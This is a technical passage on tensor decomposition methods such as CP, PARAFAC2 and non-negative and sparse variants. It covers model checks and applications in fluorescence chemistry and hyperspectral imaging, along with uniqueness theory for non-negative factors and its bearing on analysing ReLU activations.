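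Core consistency, which Rasmus Bro and Henk Kiers introduced in 2003, tests whether the CP form suits the data at a given R. It works by giving the fitted factors a chance to combine more freely:

1. Fit a CP model with R components and keep its factor matrices.
2. Use regression to find the Tucker core g that fits the array best with these factors.
3. Compare g with the ideal core t, which has a 1 wherever p = q = s and a 0 everywhere else:

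core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ_pqs (g_pqs − t_pqs)² / R)

If the components are separate products, the extra combinations don't help and the result is close to 100%. For two components the core has eight entries. A stray weight of 0.5 in one entry lowers the result to 87.5%, and stray weights of 1 in four entries lower it to −100%. The result usually falls sharply when R is too large, because two components that split one substance have nearly parallel factors. Large core weights of opposite sign can then cancel almost completely, and the regression uses them to fit small irregularities.

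Core consistency is unreliable in both directions on natural water samples. Murphy and colleagues observe that published models of dissolved organic matter with high core consistency tend to have only two to four components, often with odd spectra. Models with five or more components very often have low or negative core consistency, despite strong signs that they capture real chemistry.

Split-half analysis, which Harshman proposed, tests whether the factors depend on the particular samples. The analyst divides the samples into two halves, fits the model to each half separately and compares the spectra. A common version divides the samples into quarters, which combine into six different halves and allow three comparisons.

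The meaning of agreement between halves depends on how the samples are divided. Murphy and colleagues analysed 224 water samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay, made in February, April, July and October 2006. When they assigned the samples to four quarters in turn, the six-component spectra agreed closely. When each quarter was a single survey, the agreement was somewhat weaker but was better evidence, because it showed that the main components had not changed with the season. Two similar halves can lead to the same wrong solution, so agreement between them proves only that the halves are alike. Harshman had made the same objection to psychologists who relied on replication.

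Chemists also compare factors with evidence from outside the data, which neither of these checks does. They measure the spectrum of the pure substance and compare it with the factor. They can also add a known amount of the suspected substance to a sample. If the component has the right label, its strength should rise in proportion to the amount added, while the other components stay the same.

Even without a candidate substance, a chemist can check whether a factor's spectra could belong to a fluorescent molecule. The molecule loses energy before it emits, so its emission spectrum must lie at longer wavelengths than its excitation spectrum, usually with less than 50 nanometres of overlap. The emission spectrum normally has a single peak, and neither spectrum changes abruptly over a short range. The CP model does not impose these rules, so a factor can break them, and Murphy and colleagues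 show a five-component model that breaks several.

### Where the law fails

Some of the light that reaches the detector is not fluorescence. In Rayleigh scatter, light bounces off the sample at its original wavelength, and it is usually much brighter than the fluorescence. It appears in each table as a diagonal line where the emission and excitation wavelengths are equal. A diagonal matrix with n non-zero entries has rank n, so a CP fit would need many components to describe this line, and none of them would correspond to a substance. Chemists therefore delete this region and treat it as missing. Raman scatter is a fainter line at slightly longer wavelengths that often crosses the fluorescence peaks, so chemists usually replace it with values interpolated from both sides. This can artificially broaden a narrow peak such as tryptophan's.

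In a concentrated sample, the solution absorbs part of the excitation light before it reaches the centre of the cell and part of the emitted light on its way out. This is the inner-filter effect. It can become so strong that adding more of a substance makes the sample dimmer. For a standard cell one centimetre wide, the usual correction is

corrected signal = measured signal × 10^((A_ex + A_em)/2)

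where A_ex and A_em are the absorbances at the two wavelengths. With A_ex = 0.05 and no absorption of the emitted light, the correction is already 6%. Absorbance differs between samples, so without the correction the same substance appears to have a different spectrum in each, and the tables no longer share their factors. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97% needed the correction at 250 nanometres. The correction is typically accurate to within 5% for absorbances below 2.

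Chemists can remove scatter and correct for absorption because they know the mechanism that produces their data. They remove scatter because it isn't fluorescence, and they correct for absorption using a separate measurement. They don't base either correction on whether it makes the factors more attractive.

A different difficulty arises when samples differ mainly in total concentration. The concentrations of all substances then rise and fall together, so their sample factors are nearly parallel. Scaling every table to the same total size before the fit brings out the differences in composition, and the analyst can restore the original sizes afterwards.

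Chromatography breaks the law in its time mode. A substance that leaves the column after 300 seconds in one run may leave after 304 in the next, so its time course is not the same in every slice. Plain CP has to describe the moving peak with extra components. PARAFAC2 instead gives each run k its own matrix of time courses, F_k:

X_k = F_k D_k Bᵀ

X_k is the table of time by wavelength for run k, the columns of B are the spectra that all runs share, and the diagonal matrix D_k holds the amount of each substance. If F_k could be anything at all, every run would be a separate matrix factorization and the rotation ambiguity would return. PARAFAC2 therefore requires F_kᵀF_k to be the same matrix Φ in every run. The entries of Φ are the sums of products between the time courses, so they measure how large each peak is and how much each pair of peaks overlaps. Multiplying the table by its own transpose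 then removes the timing altogether:

X_kᵀX_k = B D_k Φ D_k Bᵀ

For example, suppose two substances have the time courses (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0). Each has a sum of squares of 6, and their overlap is 2 + 2 = 4. If both peaks arrive one step later, these three numbers stay the same and PARAFAC2 fits the run exactly. If only the second peak arrives later, the overlap falls to 1 and the model no longer holds exactly. PARAFAC2 therefore corrects for a delay common to all substances, but handles other delays only as far as they leave the overlaps roughly unchanged. This correction also makes non-negativity harder to impose, because the usual algorithm writes F_k as a rotating part times a fixed part, and no simple condition on either part makes the product non-negative.

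Natural organic matter is a harder case, because chemists do not know what the components should be. Two-thirds of the studies published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven components, though natural water presumably contains many more fluorescent substances. A component may represent a family of molecules with similar spectra, or unrelated molecules that a river delivers together. Murphy and colleagues counted 238 studies from 2011 and 2012 that applied PARAFAC to interpret real data. More than 70% used fluorescence tables, and more than 70% of those concerned natural organic matter, so about half of all these applications were in the area where the link between components and substances is least certain.

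### Unmixing images of the ground

A hyperspectral camera records a full spectrum at each pixel, typically from an aircraft or a satellite. One pixel may cover several materials, such as rock, soil and snow. The linear mixing model treats the pixel's spectrum as the average of the pure materials' spectra, weighted by the fraction of the pixel each material covers. Recovering the spectra and the fractions is called unmixing. Neither reflectance nor area can be negative, so non-negativity has a physical basis here, as it does for fluorescence. The fractions in each pixel must also add to one.

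A single image gives a matrix of pixel by wavelength, so it needs further assumptions to give a unique answer. Many matrix methods assume that each material has a pure pixel somewhere, which is a form of separability. Repeated images of the same ground, taken on different days or from different angles, offer a third mode instead. For material r the model becomes

fraction in pixel i × reflectance at wavelength j × strength in image k

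All pixels share one mode, although an image has rows and columns. Jouni, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2023) explain in *MultiHU-TD* that the complex shapes in a scene would raise the rank if rows and columns were separate modes. Each material's map would then have to be the product of a row pattern and a column pattern, which might describe a rectangular field but not a winding river.

*Multilinear Spectral Unmixing of Hyperspectral Multiangle Images* (2015) tested the idea on images whose composition was known. Veganzones, Cohen and colleagues measured graphite coal, natural coal and basalt in a laboratory from ten angles, as stand-ins for materials on Mars, and mixed the spectra by computer into images of 40,000 pixels. They capped the share of any material in a pixel at between 75% and 95%, so no pixel was pure. For each of 50 images, with and without noise, they ran a non-negative CP fit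 from ten random starts.

The maps matched the true fractions well, with an average correlation above 0.8 for all three materials. The angle between the fitted and true spectra, treated as vectors, was within 10 degrees in most cases. This is a lenient standard for broad, smooth spectra with all positive values, because the angles between them tend to be small. A spectrum that rises steadily to twice its starting value is only 11 degrees from a flat one. Graphite, which has a nearly flat spectrum, was the hardest to recover in the more heavily mixed images.

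Veganzones and colleagues also report very small reconstruction errors, but their measure divides by the number of entries as well as by the magnitude of the array. With 66.8 million entries, even an answer of all zeros would have an error of only about 0.0001. They also fixed R at 3, the true number of materials, so the experiment shows that CP can find the materials when their number is known in advance.

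The test data did not follow the CP model exactly either. Each material had a separately measured spectrum for every angle, whereas in CP a change of angle can only brighten or darken a material's whole spectrum. The recovery was good because each material's spectrum kept roughly the same shape from angle to angle.

Real scenes can depart much further from a product. In *Nonnegative Tensor CP Decomposition of Hyperspectral Data*, Veganzones, Cohen and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a season of snow cover in the French Alps. They interpreted the three factors of each component as a material's spectrum, its map and its changes over time. This holds exactly only if the snow thins in the same proportion everywhere, but snow in a valley usually melts before snow on a summit.

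Suppose an image has two pixels, a valley and a summit, and snow covers both on the first date but only the summit on the second. The table of pixel by date has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which has rank 2, so one material needs two components. These could be valley snow on the first date and summit snow on both dates, or snow everywhere on the first date and summit snow on the second. Both decompositions are non-negative and fit exactly. In each, the two components have the same spectrum, so they are parallel in the wavelength mode and Kruskal's condition fails. The fit can therefore identify snow by its spectrum without determining how the snow moved.

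Jouni and colleagues remark on "a certain challenge in interpreting the third-mode factors" in the 2016 work, perhaps because it applied CP naively. They propose a narrower interpretation, in which the third factor measures how much brighter or darker each material's spectrum becomes in each slice. This agrees with the extended linear mixing model, an existing physical model of changes in illumination, but it limits the method to third modes that affect the spectra in this way.

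*Dictionary-based Tensor Canonical Polyadic Decomposition* (2017) requires the factors of one mode to come from a library of known spectra. This can make them easier to identify, but a match with the library is no longer a test, because the method would choose a library spectrum even for a material the library lacks. *Nonnegative CP decomposition of multiangle hyperspectral data* unmixes real images from a spectrometer orbiting Mars and takes the result as evidence that an earlier correction for dust and haze had worked. That argument requires some other reason to trust the factors.

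### Four conditions

The amino-acid factors deserve their names because four conditions hold together:

1. **A multilinear law.** A mechanism that people have established without the decomposition makes every entry a sum over causes, and each cause contributes a product of one number per mode. A small fitting error does not establish this, since enough components can fit any array. A known law also tells the analyst in advance where the products will fail, as with scatter.
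2. **Signs fixed by physics.** Every factor under a non-negativity constraint estimates a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a concentration or an area. Non-negative data are not enough. The responses in the two-unit example were all positive, yet one exact factorization of them had negative entries.
3. **A rank that counts real things.** The number of components equals the number of causes that vary separately, and there is some way to count these causes other than by fitting. The amino-acid samples meet this condition because a chemist prepared them. River water and melting snow do not.
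4. **Independent reference measurements.** Someone can measure or change the supposed cause without using the factors, and the result could have contradicted them. A pure spectrum and an added dose of tryptophan both qualify. Split-half agreement does not, because it compares one fit with another.

The first three conditions matter most when the fourth is missing. The analysts who measured amino acids in plasma had no reference spectra for the three interfering substances, but they could still separate these from the amino acids because all six substances followed the same law. Any error in the separation would have shown up in the amino-acid concentrations, which the analysts could check.

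## What non-negativity adds, 1999 to 2026

Chemists require non-negative factors because a concentration cannot be negative. In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung promoted non-negative matrix factorization for a reason that does not depend on physical limits. Patterns that can only be added cannot cancel each other's errors, so each should be a part of the whole, as a nose is part of a face. Lim and Comon (2009), in *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors*, point out that earlier papers had studied such factorizations and that one of the main novelties in Lee and Seung's version was its measure of error.

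In 2003 David Donoho and Victoria Stodden asked when the parts are correct. They are not always correct, because the two-unit example had two non-negative factorizations with different components.

### Cones between the data and the axes

Let X be a matrix of units by stimuli, factorized as X = AB. Each column of X holds the responses of all units to one stimulus. In NMF, that column is a mixture of the R unit factors (the columns of A) with non-negative weights. All such mixtures form a cone. Computing an NMF therefore means finding R vectors whose cone contains every column of X and stays inside the region where no coordinate is negative.

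In the two-unit example, the data columns are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The fit is exact whenever the first unit factor points anywhere between (1, 0) and (2, 1) and the second anywhere between (1, 2) and (0, 1). The factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the widest possible cone, and (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the narrowest.

An NMF with two or more components can be unique only if both factor matrices contain zeros. Suppose R is at least 2 and B has no zeros. We can add a small multiple of one unit factor to another, which keeps A non-negative, and compensate by subtracting the same multiple of one row of B from another. B stays positive if the multiple is small enough, and the product does not change, so there are infinitely many non-negative factorizations. The same argument works with A and B exchanged.

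Separability is the simplest condition on where the zeros are. A factor matrix is separable if every component has a position where it alone is nonzero. For the stimulus factors, this means each component has a pure stimulus, one that evokes only that component. The data column for a pure stimulus is a multiple of one unit factor, so the unit factors are the edges of the cone generated by the data columns, and fast algorithms can find them. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions*, 2025) trace the idea to the pure-pixel assumption of hyperspectral imaging and credit Donoho and Stodden with naming it.

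If the number of components equals the rank of the data, only one factorization has separable stimulus factors. But factorizations without pure stimuli can also fit the data. In the two-unit example, assuming pure stimuli gives the unit factors (2, 1) and (1, 2), while assuming pure units gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both factorizations fit the data, and each is the only one that satisfies its assumption.

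The conflict disappears if both factor matrices are separable. Wang and Yuan prove that the factorization is then unique among all non-negative factorizations with R components. The condition is also visible in the data: there must be R units and R stimuli such that each of these units responds to exactly one of these stimuli, and each to a different one. For example, let the responses of three units to three stimuli be

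| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Units 1 and 3 and stimuli 1 and 3 form the required pattern for two components. We can recover each component without fitting by multiplying the column of its pure stimulus by the row of its pure unit and dividing by the entry where they cross. The first component is (1, 1, 0) in both modes, the second is (0, 1, 1) in both modes, and their sum reproduces the table.

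### The sufficiently scattered condition

Pure stimuli are a strong assumption, because a photograph that evokes one component usually evokes others. The sufficiently scattered condition instead requires stimuli that lack some components.

With three components, each stimulus has three weights. If we scale them to sum to 1, the stimulus becomes a point in a triangle. A pure stimulus lies at a corner, a stimulus that lacks one component lies on a side, and a stimulus that evokes all three lies inside. Separability requires a stimulus at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the smallest polygon around all the stimuli contains the circle inscribed in the triangle. For R components the circle becomes a cone, the set of non-negative vectors x with

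Σ_r x_r ≥ √(R − 1) · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A second, technical requirement rules out borderline cases.

The circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, so the polygon must include a stretch of every side around the midpoint. Some stimuli must therefore lie on each side of the triangle, where at least one weight is exactly zero. Suppose six stimuli each evoke two of the three components in the ratio 3 : 1, covering every pair in both orders. No stimulus evokes one component alone, but the hexagon they form contains the circle. With a ratio of 3 : 2, the hexagon would cut through the circle and the condition would fail. The borderline ratio is 2 : 1, where the hexagon touches the circle at three additional points.

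Even when the stimulus factors meet this condition, other non-negative factorizations may fit. The uniqueness theorem applies to minimum-volume NMF, which scales each component's weights over the stimuli to sum to 1, then chooses the exact factorization whose unit factors enclose the smallest volume. The theorem does not require the unit factors to be non-negative. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a related one-sided model.

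In the two-unit example, the unit factors (2, 1) and (1, 2) span a parallelogram of area 3. The alternative unit factors, once scaled, are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which span an area of 9, so the minimum-volume method selects the first pair. If the alternative is true, the method returns the wrong factors. The theorem doesn't rule out this error, because the true stimulus factors would then be (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have no zeros.

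### Non-negative rank

The sign constraint can also change the number of components. For example, suppose four units respond to four stimuli with (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). With one row per unit, the fourth row of the response matrix is the second plus the third minus the first, so the matrix has rank 3.

Its non-negative rank is 4. Each non-negative component is positive on a rectangle, which pairs every unit in one set with every stimulus in another. The rectangle cannot include a zero of the data, because no other component could cancel the positive value there. The data has 1s where unit 1 meets stimulus 1, unit 2 meets stimulus 3, unit 3 meets stimulus 2 and unit 4 meets stimulus 4. Any rectangle that includes two of these four 1s also includes a zero. For example, a rectangle that includes the first two also includes the zero where unit 1 meets stimulus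 3. Each of the four 1s therefore needs its own component.

Lim and Comon interpret the non-negative rank in terms of probability. Dividing a non-negative array by its total turns it into a table of joint probabilities. A non-negative CP decomposition with R components then describes a hidden variable with R possible values, and the modes are independent given its value. The non-negative rank is the smallest R that can explain the table. Since every non-negative array has such a description, a good fit does not by itself show that the hidden variable exists.

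Qi, Comon and Lim (2016) prove in *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* that the rank and the non-negative rank are equal for almost every non-negative tensor whose non-negative rank is below a limit set by the size of the array. If almost every real tensor of the same rank has a unique decomposition, the non-negative decomposition is unique as well. The theory of unconstrained decompositions already covers these cases. The non-negativity constraint matters more when the data follow the model only approximately, and for the sparse tensors that "almost every" leaves out.

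### The W tensor and the missing best fit

A small array from quantum physics, the W tensor, shows what can go wrong with an approximate fit. It is a 2 × 2 × 2 array with a 1 at positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) and zeros elsewhere. Writing e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), it is a sum of three components:

W = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₂ + e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁

Two components can come as close to it as we like. For any positive number t, take the vectors u = (1, t) and v = (1, −t) and form

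(1/2t) · u ⊗ u ⊗ u − (1/2t) · v ⊗ v ⊗ v

Most of the terms cancel, and the result equals W except for an entry of t² at position (2, 2, 2). With t = 0.1, the error is 0.01 and each component has a largest entry of size 5. With t = 0.01, the error falls to 0.0001, but the largest entries grow to size 50.

The error never reaches zero, because W has rank 3. Jennrich's argument gives a quick proof. The slices of W are X₁, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and X₂, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). X₂X₁⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and all its eigenvectors are multiples of (1, 0). If W were a sum of two components, X₂X₁⁻¹ would have two independent eigenvectors.

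So W has no best fit with two components. An algorithm that looks for one produces ever larger components of opposite sign, and the factors it returns depend on when it stops. Harshman and his colleagues called this PARAFAC degeneracy. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* shows that a randomly chosen tensor also has a positive probability of lacking a best fit for some number of components below its rank.

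Rasmus Bro never saw degeneracy when he fitted non-negative factors to non-negative chemical data. Harshman conjectured that it could not occur there, and Lim and Comon proved him right in an article dedicated to his memory. Their proof has four steps:

1. Scale every factor so that its entries sum to 1, and give each component a separate weight that records its size.
2. Since no entry is negative, the entries of the fitted array sum to the total of the weights.
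3. If a weight grows without limit, so does the fitted array, and it moves away from the data. For W, whose entries sum to 3, a fit of all zeros has a total absolute error of 3. Any fit at least as good as that has weights that total at most 6.
4. The search can therefore ignore all larger weights. What remains is a closed and bounded set, and a continuous error has a minimum on such a set.

The result holds for any number of components and any norm for measuring error. For W, keeping two of its three components gives a squared error of 1. Other non-negative fits with two components may do better, but their errors cannot approach zero, and a best fit exists.

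The sign constraint has to apply to the factors, not only to the array being decomposed. Every approximation to W above is a non-negative array whose nonzero entries are three 1s and one t², and minus signs appear only in its components. ReLU activations are also non-negative, but an unconstrained CP fit to them can still degenerate.

Qi, Comon and Lim (2014) proved in *Uniqueness of Nonnegative Tensor Approximations* that almost every non-negative tensor has a unique best non-negative approximation with R components. They also proved that, for a tensor with all positive entries, fitting the best single component, subtracting it and repeating almost never finds this approximation.

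Even when the best approximation is a unique array, that array might have several decompositions. In 2016, Qi and colleagues ruled this out for up to three components. For R > 3 components, they proved that the decomposition is unique under some conditions on the size of the array, provided the approximation does not lie on the boundary of the set of arrays with non-negative rank at most R. Zeros in the factors can put the approximation on this boundary, and the non-negativity constraint tends to produce zeros. This result is therefore less likely to apply to the sparse fits that look easiest to interpret.

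### Counting the rivals that supports rule out

The support of a factor is the set of positions where it is not zero. Supports limited the possible non-negative components of the 4 × 4 matrix, and in September 2026 Wang and Yuan turned the same idea into a uniqueness criterion for tensors. Their criterion takes a specific exact decomposition and tests whether any other non-negative decomposition can produce the same array.

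If a rival decomposition exists, Wang and Yuan divide the original components into the smallest groups that a group of rival components could replace. Within such a group, a rival factor can be non-zero only where at least one of the original factors in that mode is non-zero. The original components in the group must also overlap enough to exchange some of their content. If they fell into two sets too far apart to do so, each set could be replaced separately, and the group would not be the smallest.

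The scattering term τ(S) measures how hard it is to connect a subset S of the components. For two components and one mode, there are three possible costs:

- The cost is infinite if the two factors are never non-zero at the same position.
- It is 0 if they share a position where the sign constraint limits how the factors of S can combine.
- It is 1 if they share positions but none of these limits the combinations.

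The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) illustrate the last case. Adding α times the first to β times the second gives (α, α + β, β). For this to be non-negative, the outer entries require α and β to be non-negative, and the middle entry adds no further constraint. The two vectors share only the middle position, so their cost is 1. A rival that combines them in any other way needs a vector outside the plane they span, which adds one dimension.

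Two components are linked if at most one mode has a non-zero value for that pair. Selecting a mode changes all of its values of 1 to 0 but leaves its infinite values unchanged. The scattering term τ(S) is the smallest number of modes that must be selected for links to connect all the components in S, directly or through others. If selecting every mode is not enough, τ(S) is infinite.

Wang and Yuan add this term to the dimension budget of Lovitz and Petrov. With d_j(S) as the dimension that the factors of S span in mode j, the criterion has two thresholds. If every subset of two or more components satisfies

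Σ_j (d_j(S) − 1) + τ(S) ≥ 2|S| − 2

then no non-negative decomposition has fewer components, so their number is the non-negative rank. If every such subset reaches 2|S| − 1, the decomposition is also the only non-negative one with that number of components.

Both thresholds follow from one inequality. If q rival components can replace p original ones, and no smaller exchange is possible within the group, then the left-hand side is at most p + q − 2. A shorter rival decomposition must contain a group in which q is at most p − 1, so the left-hand side is at most 2p − 3. A different decomposition of the same minimal length must contain a group with p = q ≥ 2, so the left-hand side is at most 2p − 2. Each threshold is one more than the corresponding limit, so meeting it rules out that kind of rival.

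This criterion covers some components that an unconstrained CP fit cannot separate. Suppose two groups of units respond to different stimuli with the same time course. Let the unit factors be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and let the stimulus factors be the same two vectors. The dimension budget is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, one short of the 3 that a pair requires. The costs are 1 for units, 1 for stimuli and 0 for time. The components can be linked at the cost of one mode, so the scattering term is 1 and the decomposition is unique. This example is the earlier three-by-three table repeated over time. Each component has a pure unit and a pure stimulus, and these zeros make the decomposition unique without different time courses.

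### One array with two unique answers

For the W tensor, the scattering term is infinite because any two components have disjoint supports in two modes and so cannot be connected. Its non-negative decomposition into three components is therefore unique, even though the factor dimensions alone contribute only 2 for each pair and 3 for the full set, below the 3 and 5 that the Lovitz-Petrov condition requires.

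Without the sign constraint, W has infinitely many decompositions into three components. For every positive t,

W = (1/2t) · u ⊗ u ⊗ u − (1/2t) · v ⊗ v ⊗ v − t² · e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂

with u = (1, t) and v = (1, −t) as before. Wang and Yuan construct similar examples for every larger number of components. In each of them the non-negative decomposition is unique and the unconstrained one is not.

A small change to W shows why it matters whether the constraint is appropriate. Adding a fourth 1 at position (2, 2, 2) gives the two-component approximation with t = 1, which equals half of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) minus half of (1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1). Each mode has two independent factors, so the Kruskal ranks sum to 6 and this is the only decomposition into two components.

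The non-negative decomposition has four components, while two are enough when subtraction is allowed. Both decompositions fit exactly and are provably unique. Any two of the four 1s differ in two of their three indices, so a non-negative component that covered both would also cover a zero. Each 1 therefore needs its own component.

The second analyst would be right about fluorescence, since substances cannot emit negative light. But a unit in a neural network can subtract one signal from another before its ReLU, so its non-negative output is consistent with both accounts.

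### How often supports help

Wang and Yuan tested their criterion on random decompositions with three modes and five components. They varied the number n of positions in each mode and the probability p that an entry of a factor is non-zero, and drew 500 decompositions for each combination of n and p. Non-zero entries were random whole numbers from 1 to 999, so they could check every condition exactly.

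The largest gain over the Lovitz-Petrov condition was at n = 12 and p = 0.04, where the share of decompositions guaranteed to be unique was 0.60 higher. At this density, about 79% of the factors have exactly one non-zero entry, the minimum Wang and Yuan allowed. As a result, about half of all components consist of a single cell of the array, such as one unit responding to one stimulus at one moment, which makes them easy to identify but almost useless as summaries.

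At the other extreme, where every factor is positive at every position, the gain disappears. Any two factors then share all positions, including those where the sign constraint is active, so all costs and the scattering term are 0, and the criterion is again the Lovitz-Petrov condition.

Failing the criterion does not prove that a rival exists, but in these simulations one usually did. Among decompositions with n = 6, 5,621 failed. Wang and Yuan found an exact non-negative alternative for 5,507 of them, or 98%, and could not settle the remaining 114. Nearly all the alternatives came from constructions that involve only two components. One of these applies when the two components have the same factor, up to scale, in one mode. If their factors in the other modes are x₁, y₁ and x₂, y₂, then

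x₁ ⊗ y₁ + x₂ ⊗ y₂ = x₁ ⊗ (y₁ + t·y₂) + (x₂ − t·x₁) ⊗ y₂

The right-hand side stays non-negative for small t if x₂ is positive wherever x₁ is. In a network, this would happen if two components had the same time course and the larger one included every unit in the smaller one. Part of the larger component could then move to the smaller one without changing the data. An analyst can check the fitted factors for such nested supports.

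Checking the whole criterion subset by subset is slow, as it is for the Lovitz-Petrov condition. An entry of 0.001 also counts as non-zero, although replacing it with 0 can change a cost from 1 to infinity. The theorem assumes an exact decomposition, so it gives no threshold below which an entry can safely be ignored.

### Non-negative Tucker models

The form of the Tucker decomposition does not make its factors unique, so uniqueness has to come from zeros in the factors. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Zhou, Cichocki and colleagues, 2014) recommends the non-negative version for extracting "physically meaningful" components. According to Saha and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also stated that the non-negative Tucker decomposition of a three-way array is unique if the NMF of each of the array's three unfoldings is unique. Each unfolding is a matrix that keeps one mode and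 merges the other two.

Later work put conditions on the factors themselves. Joshua Agterberg and Anru Zhang studied data in which each factor describes a community and its entries record how strongly each member belongs. Such factors are separable when every community has at least one pure member, who belongs to no other community. Agterberg and Zhang proved that the decomposition is unique among those with separable factors, provided that the rank of every unfolding equals the number of factors in its mode.

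Saha and colleagues replaced the pure-member assumption with the sufficiently scattered condition. For three-way arrays, they gave five procedures that recover the true factors. Depending on the procedure, some of the core's slices, combinations of them, or the core's unfoldings must have full column rank. As in minimum-volume NMF, the procedures choose among exact decompositions by minimizing a volume, here that of the core's slices or unfoldings.

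Most of these results do not require the core to be non-negative. A unit factor and a stimulus factor could each be non-negative while their interaction has a negative weight, which suits a system that can subtract. But the analyst chooses the volume criterion, and there is no known reason why training a network would produce small volumes. Saha and colleagues prove their results only for exact decompositions and leave noise to later research.

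### Zeros in ReLU activations

All of these conditions require zeros in the factors, but the exact zeros that a ReLU produces are in the data being decomposed.

In an exact non-negative fit, if a unit is silent for some stimulus at some time, every component must be zero there, because the components cannot cancel each other out. Each component's value is a product of three numbers, one from each factor, so at least one of its factors must be zero at the corresponding position.

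An approximate fit need not preserve any of these zeros. Suppose each of 100 units has an activation of 0 for one of 100 stimuli and 1 for the rest, and no two units are silent for the same stimulus. This matrix has rank 100, so an exact fit needs at least 100 components. The best fit with one component has the value 0.99 everywhere, so it loses all 100 zeros, and neither of its factors contains a zero. An analyst would probably still accept this fit, because it accounts for 99% of the sum of squares.

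The proportion of silent units in a layer is therefore no evidence that a factorization of the layer is unique. An analyst has to check the supports of the fitted factors, and the result applies only to the fitted array, which may differ from the recorded one. The non-negativity constraint can also create zeros in the fitted factors by itself. In the earlier example of non-negative least squares, it replaced a weight of −1 with 0, even though an exact fit had to subtract that pattern.

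## What sparsity adds, and a thresholded unit that defeats both constraints

The sign constraint produces zeros in the factors only as a side effect. A sparse CP decomposition builds zeros into the fit, with or without a sign constraint. A component that involves 12 units is easier to inspect than one that involves 4,000. Zeros in the right places can also make a factorization unique, but most sparse methods come with no proof of uniqueness.

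### Penalties and limits

The most common way to make factors sparse is to add an L1 penalty to the squared error. The penalty for each factor is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, multiplied by a constant λ that the analyst chooses. When components are fitted one at a time, the penalty moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that amount in absolute value to zero. If the amount is 0.5, the factor (3, 0.4, −0.2) becomes (2.5, 0, 0).

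The alternative is to limit the number of non-zero entries. The program keeps the s largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so with s = 1 the same factor becomes (3, 0, 0). The remaining entry keeps its size, but the analyst has to choose s.

An L1 penalty on only one mode does not work, because a CP fit leaves the scale of each factor open. Suppose the analyst penalizes only the unit factors. Dividing them all by 100 and multiplying the matching stimulus factors by 100 leaves the fitted array unchanged but cuts the penalty to 1% of its value, and a larger divisor cuts it further. Cohen and Leplat (2024) prove in *Efficient Algorithms for Regularized Nonnegative Scale-invariant Low-rank Approximation Models* that the penalized cost can get arbitrarily close to the lowest unpenalized cost but never reaches it, unless an array of zeros is already the best fit. The penalty therefore has no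 effect on which array fits best, and the program keeps shrinking the unit factors.

One remedy is to fix the scale of the factors in the other modes, for example by giving each a length of 1. The other is to penalize all modes, which has a less obvious effect. Let α, β and γ be the L1 norms of one component's three factors, and let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the penalty weights of the three modes. The program can rescale the factors as long as the product αβγ stays the same, and the cheapest scaling makes the three penalty terms equal. The component then costs

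3 · (λ₁λ₂λ₃ · αβγ)^(1/3)

The penalties on separate factors have become a single penalty on the whole component. This penalty can remove a component altogether, which Cohen and Leplat consider useful for choosing R. The formula contains only the product of the three weights, so weights of 8, 1 and 1 give the same components as weights of 2, 2 and 2. An analyst who raises the weight on the unit mode to get sparser unit factors therefore strengthens the penalty on all three modes.

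### Components as co-clusters

If all three factors of a component are sparse, its non-zeros fill a block of the array: a set of units, a set of stimuli and a set of times. Finding such blocks is called co-clustering. Papalexakis, Sidiropoulos and Bro made the connection in *From k-means to higher-way co-clustering: Multilinear decomposition with sparse latent factors* (2013). K-means, a standard method for sorting items into groups, puts every item into exactly one group. Blocks from a sparse CP fit can overlap, as *Sparse Logistic Tensor Decomposition for Binary Data* (2021) points out, and a unit may belong to none of them.

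In an example with data on relations between countries, that work fits four components and limits the number of non-zeros only in the relation factors. The non-zero entries show which relations matter in each component. The country factors have no exact zeros, so the reader has to judge which countries belong to a cluster. Neutral countries have values close to zero.

For activations, a co-cluster would be a group of units that respond to a group of stimuli during some period. If two overlapping co-clusters can exchange part of their content, as components with nested supports can, their borders depend on the method.

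### Recovering sparse factors from noisy data

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Provable Sparse Tensor Decomposition*, show what sparsity can do once uniqueness is settled. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from guesses for the stimulus factor b and the time factor c. For each unit, multiply every activation by the matching entries of b and c and add up the results. This gives a new unit factor.
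2. Keep its s largest entries, set the others to zero and rescale the factor to length 1.
3. Update the stimulus and time factors in the same way, and repeat until the factors stop changing.
4. Run the procedure from many starting points, sort the results into R clusters and take the centre of each cluster as a component.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the true factors have at most d non-zeros each, the starting points are suitable and the noise is low enough, the error of the recovered factors has two parts. The first comes only from noise within small blocks with at most d + s positions per mode, whereas an ordinary fit is affected by noise from the whole array. The second is proportional to √R/d and remains even without noise, because the true factors may overlap.

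The theorem assumes that the true decomposition is unique. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing Kruskal's theorem and results that hold for almost every tensor but may fail for sparse ones. Their proof also requires the factors within each mode to be nearly perpendicular. Sparsity therefore makes the estimates more accurate without making the factors unique.

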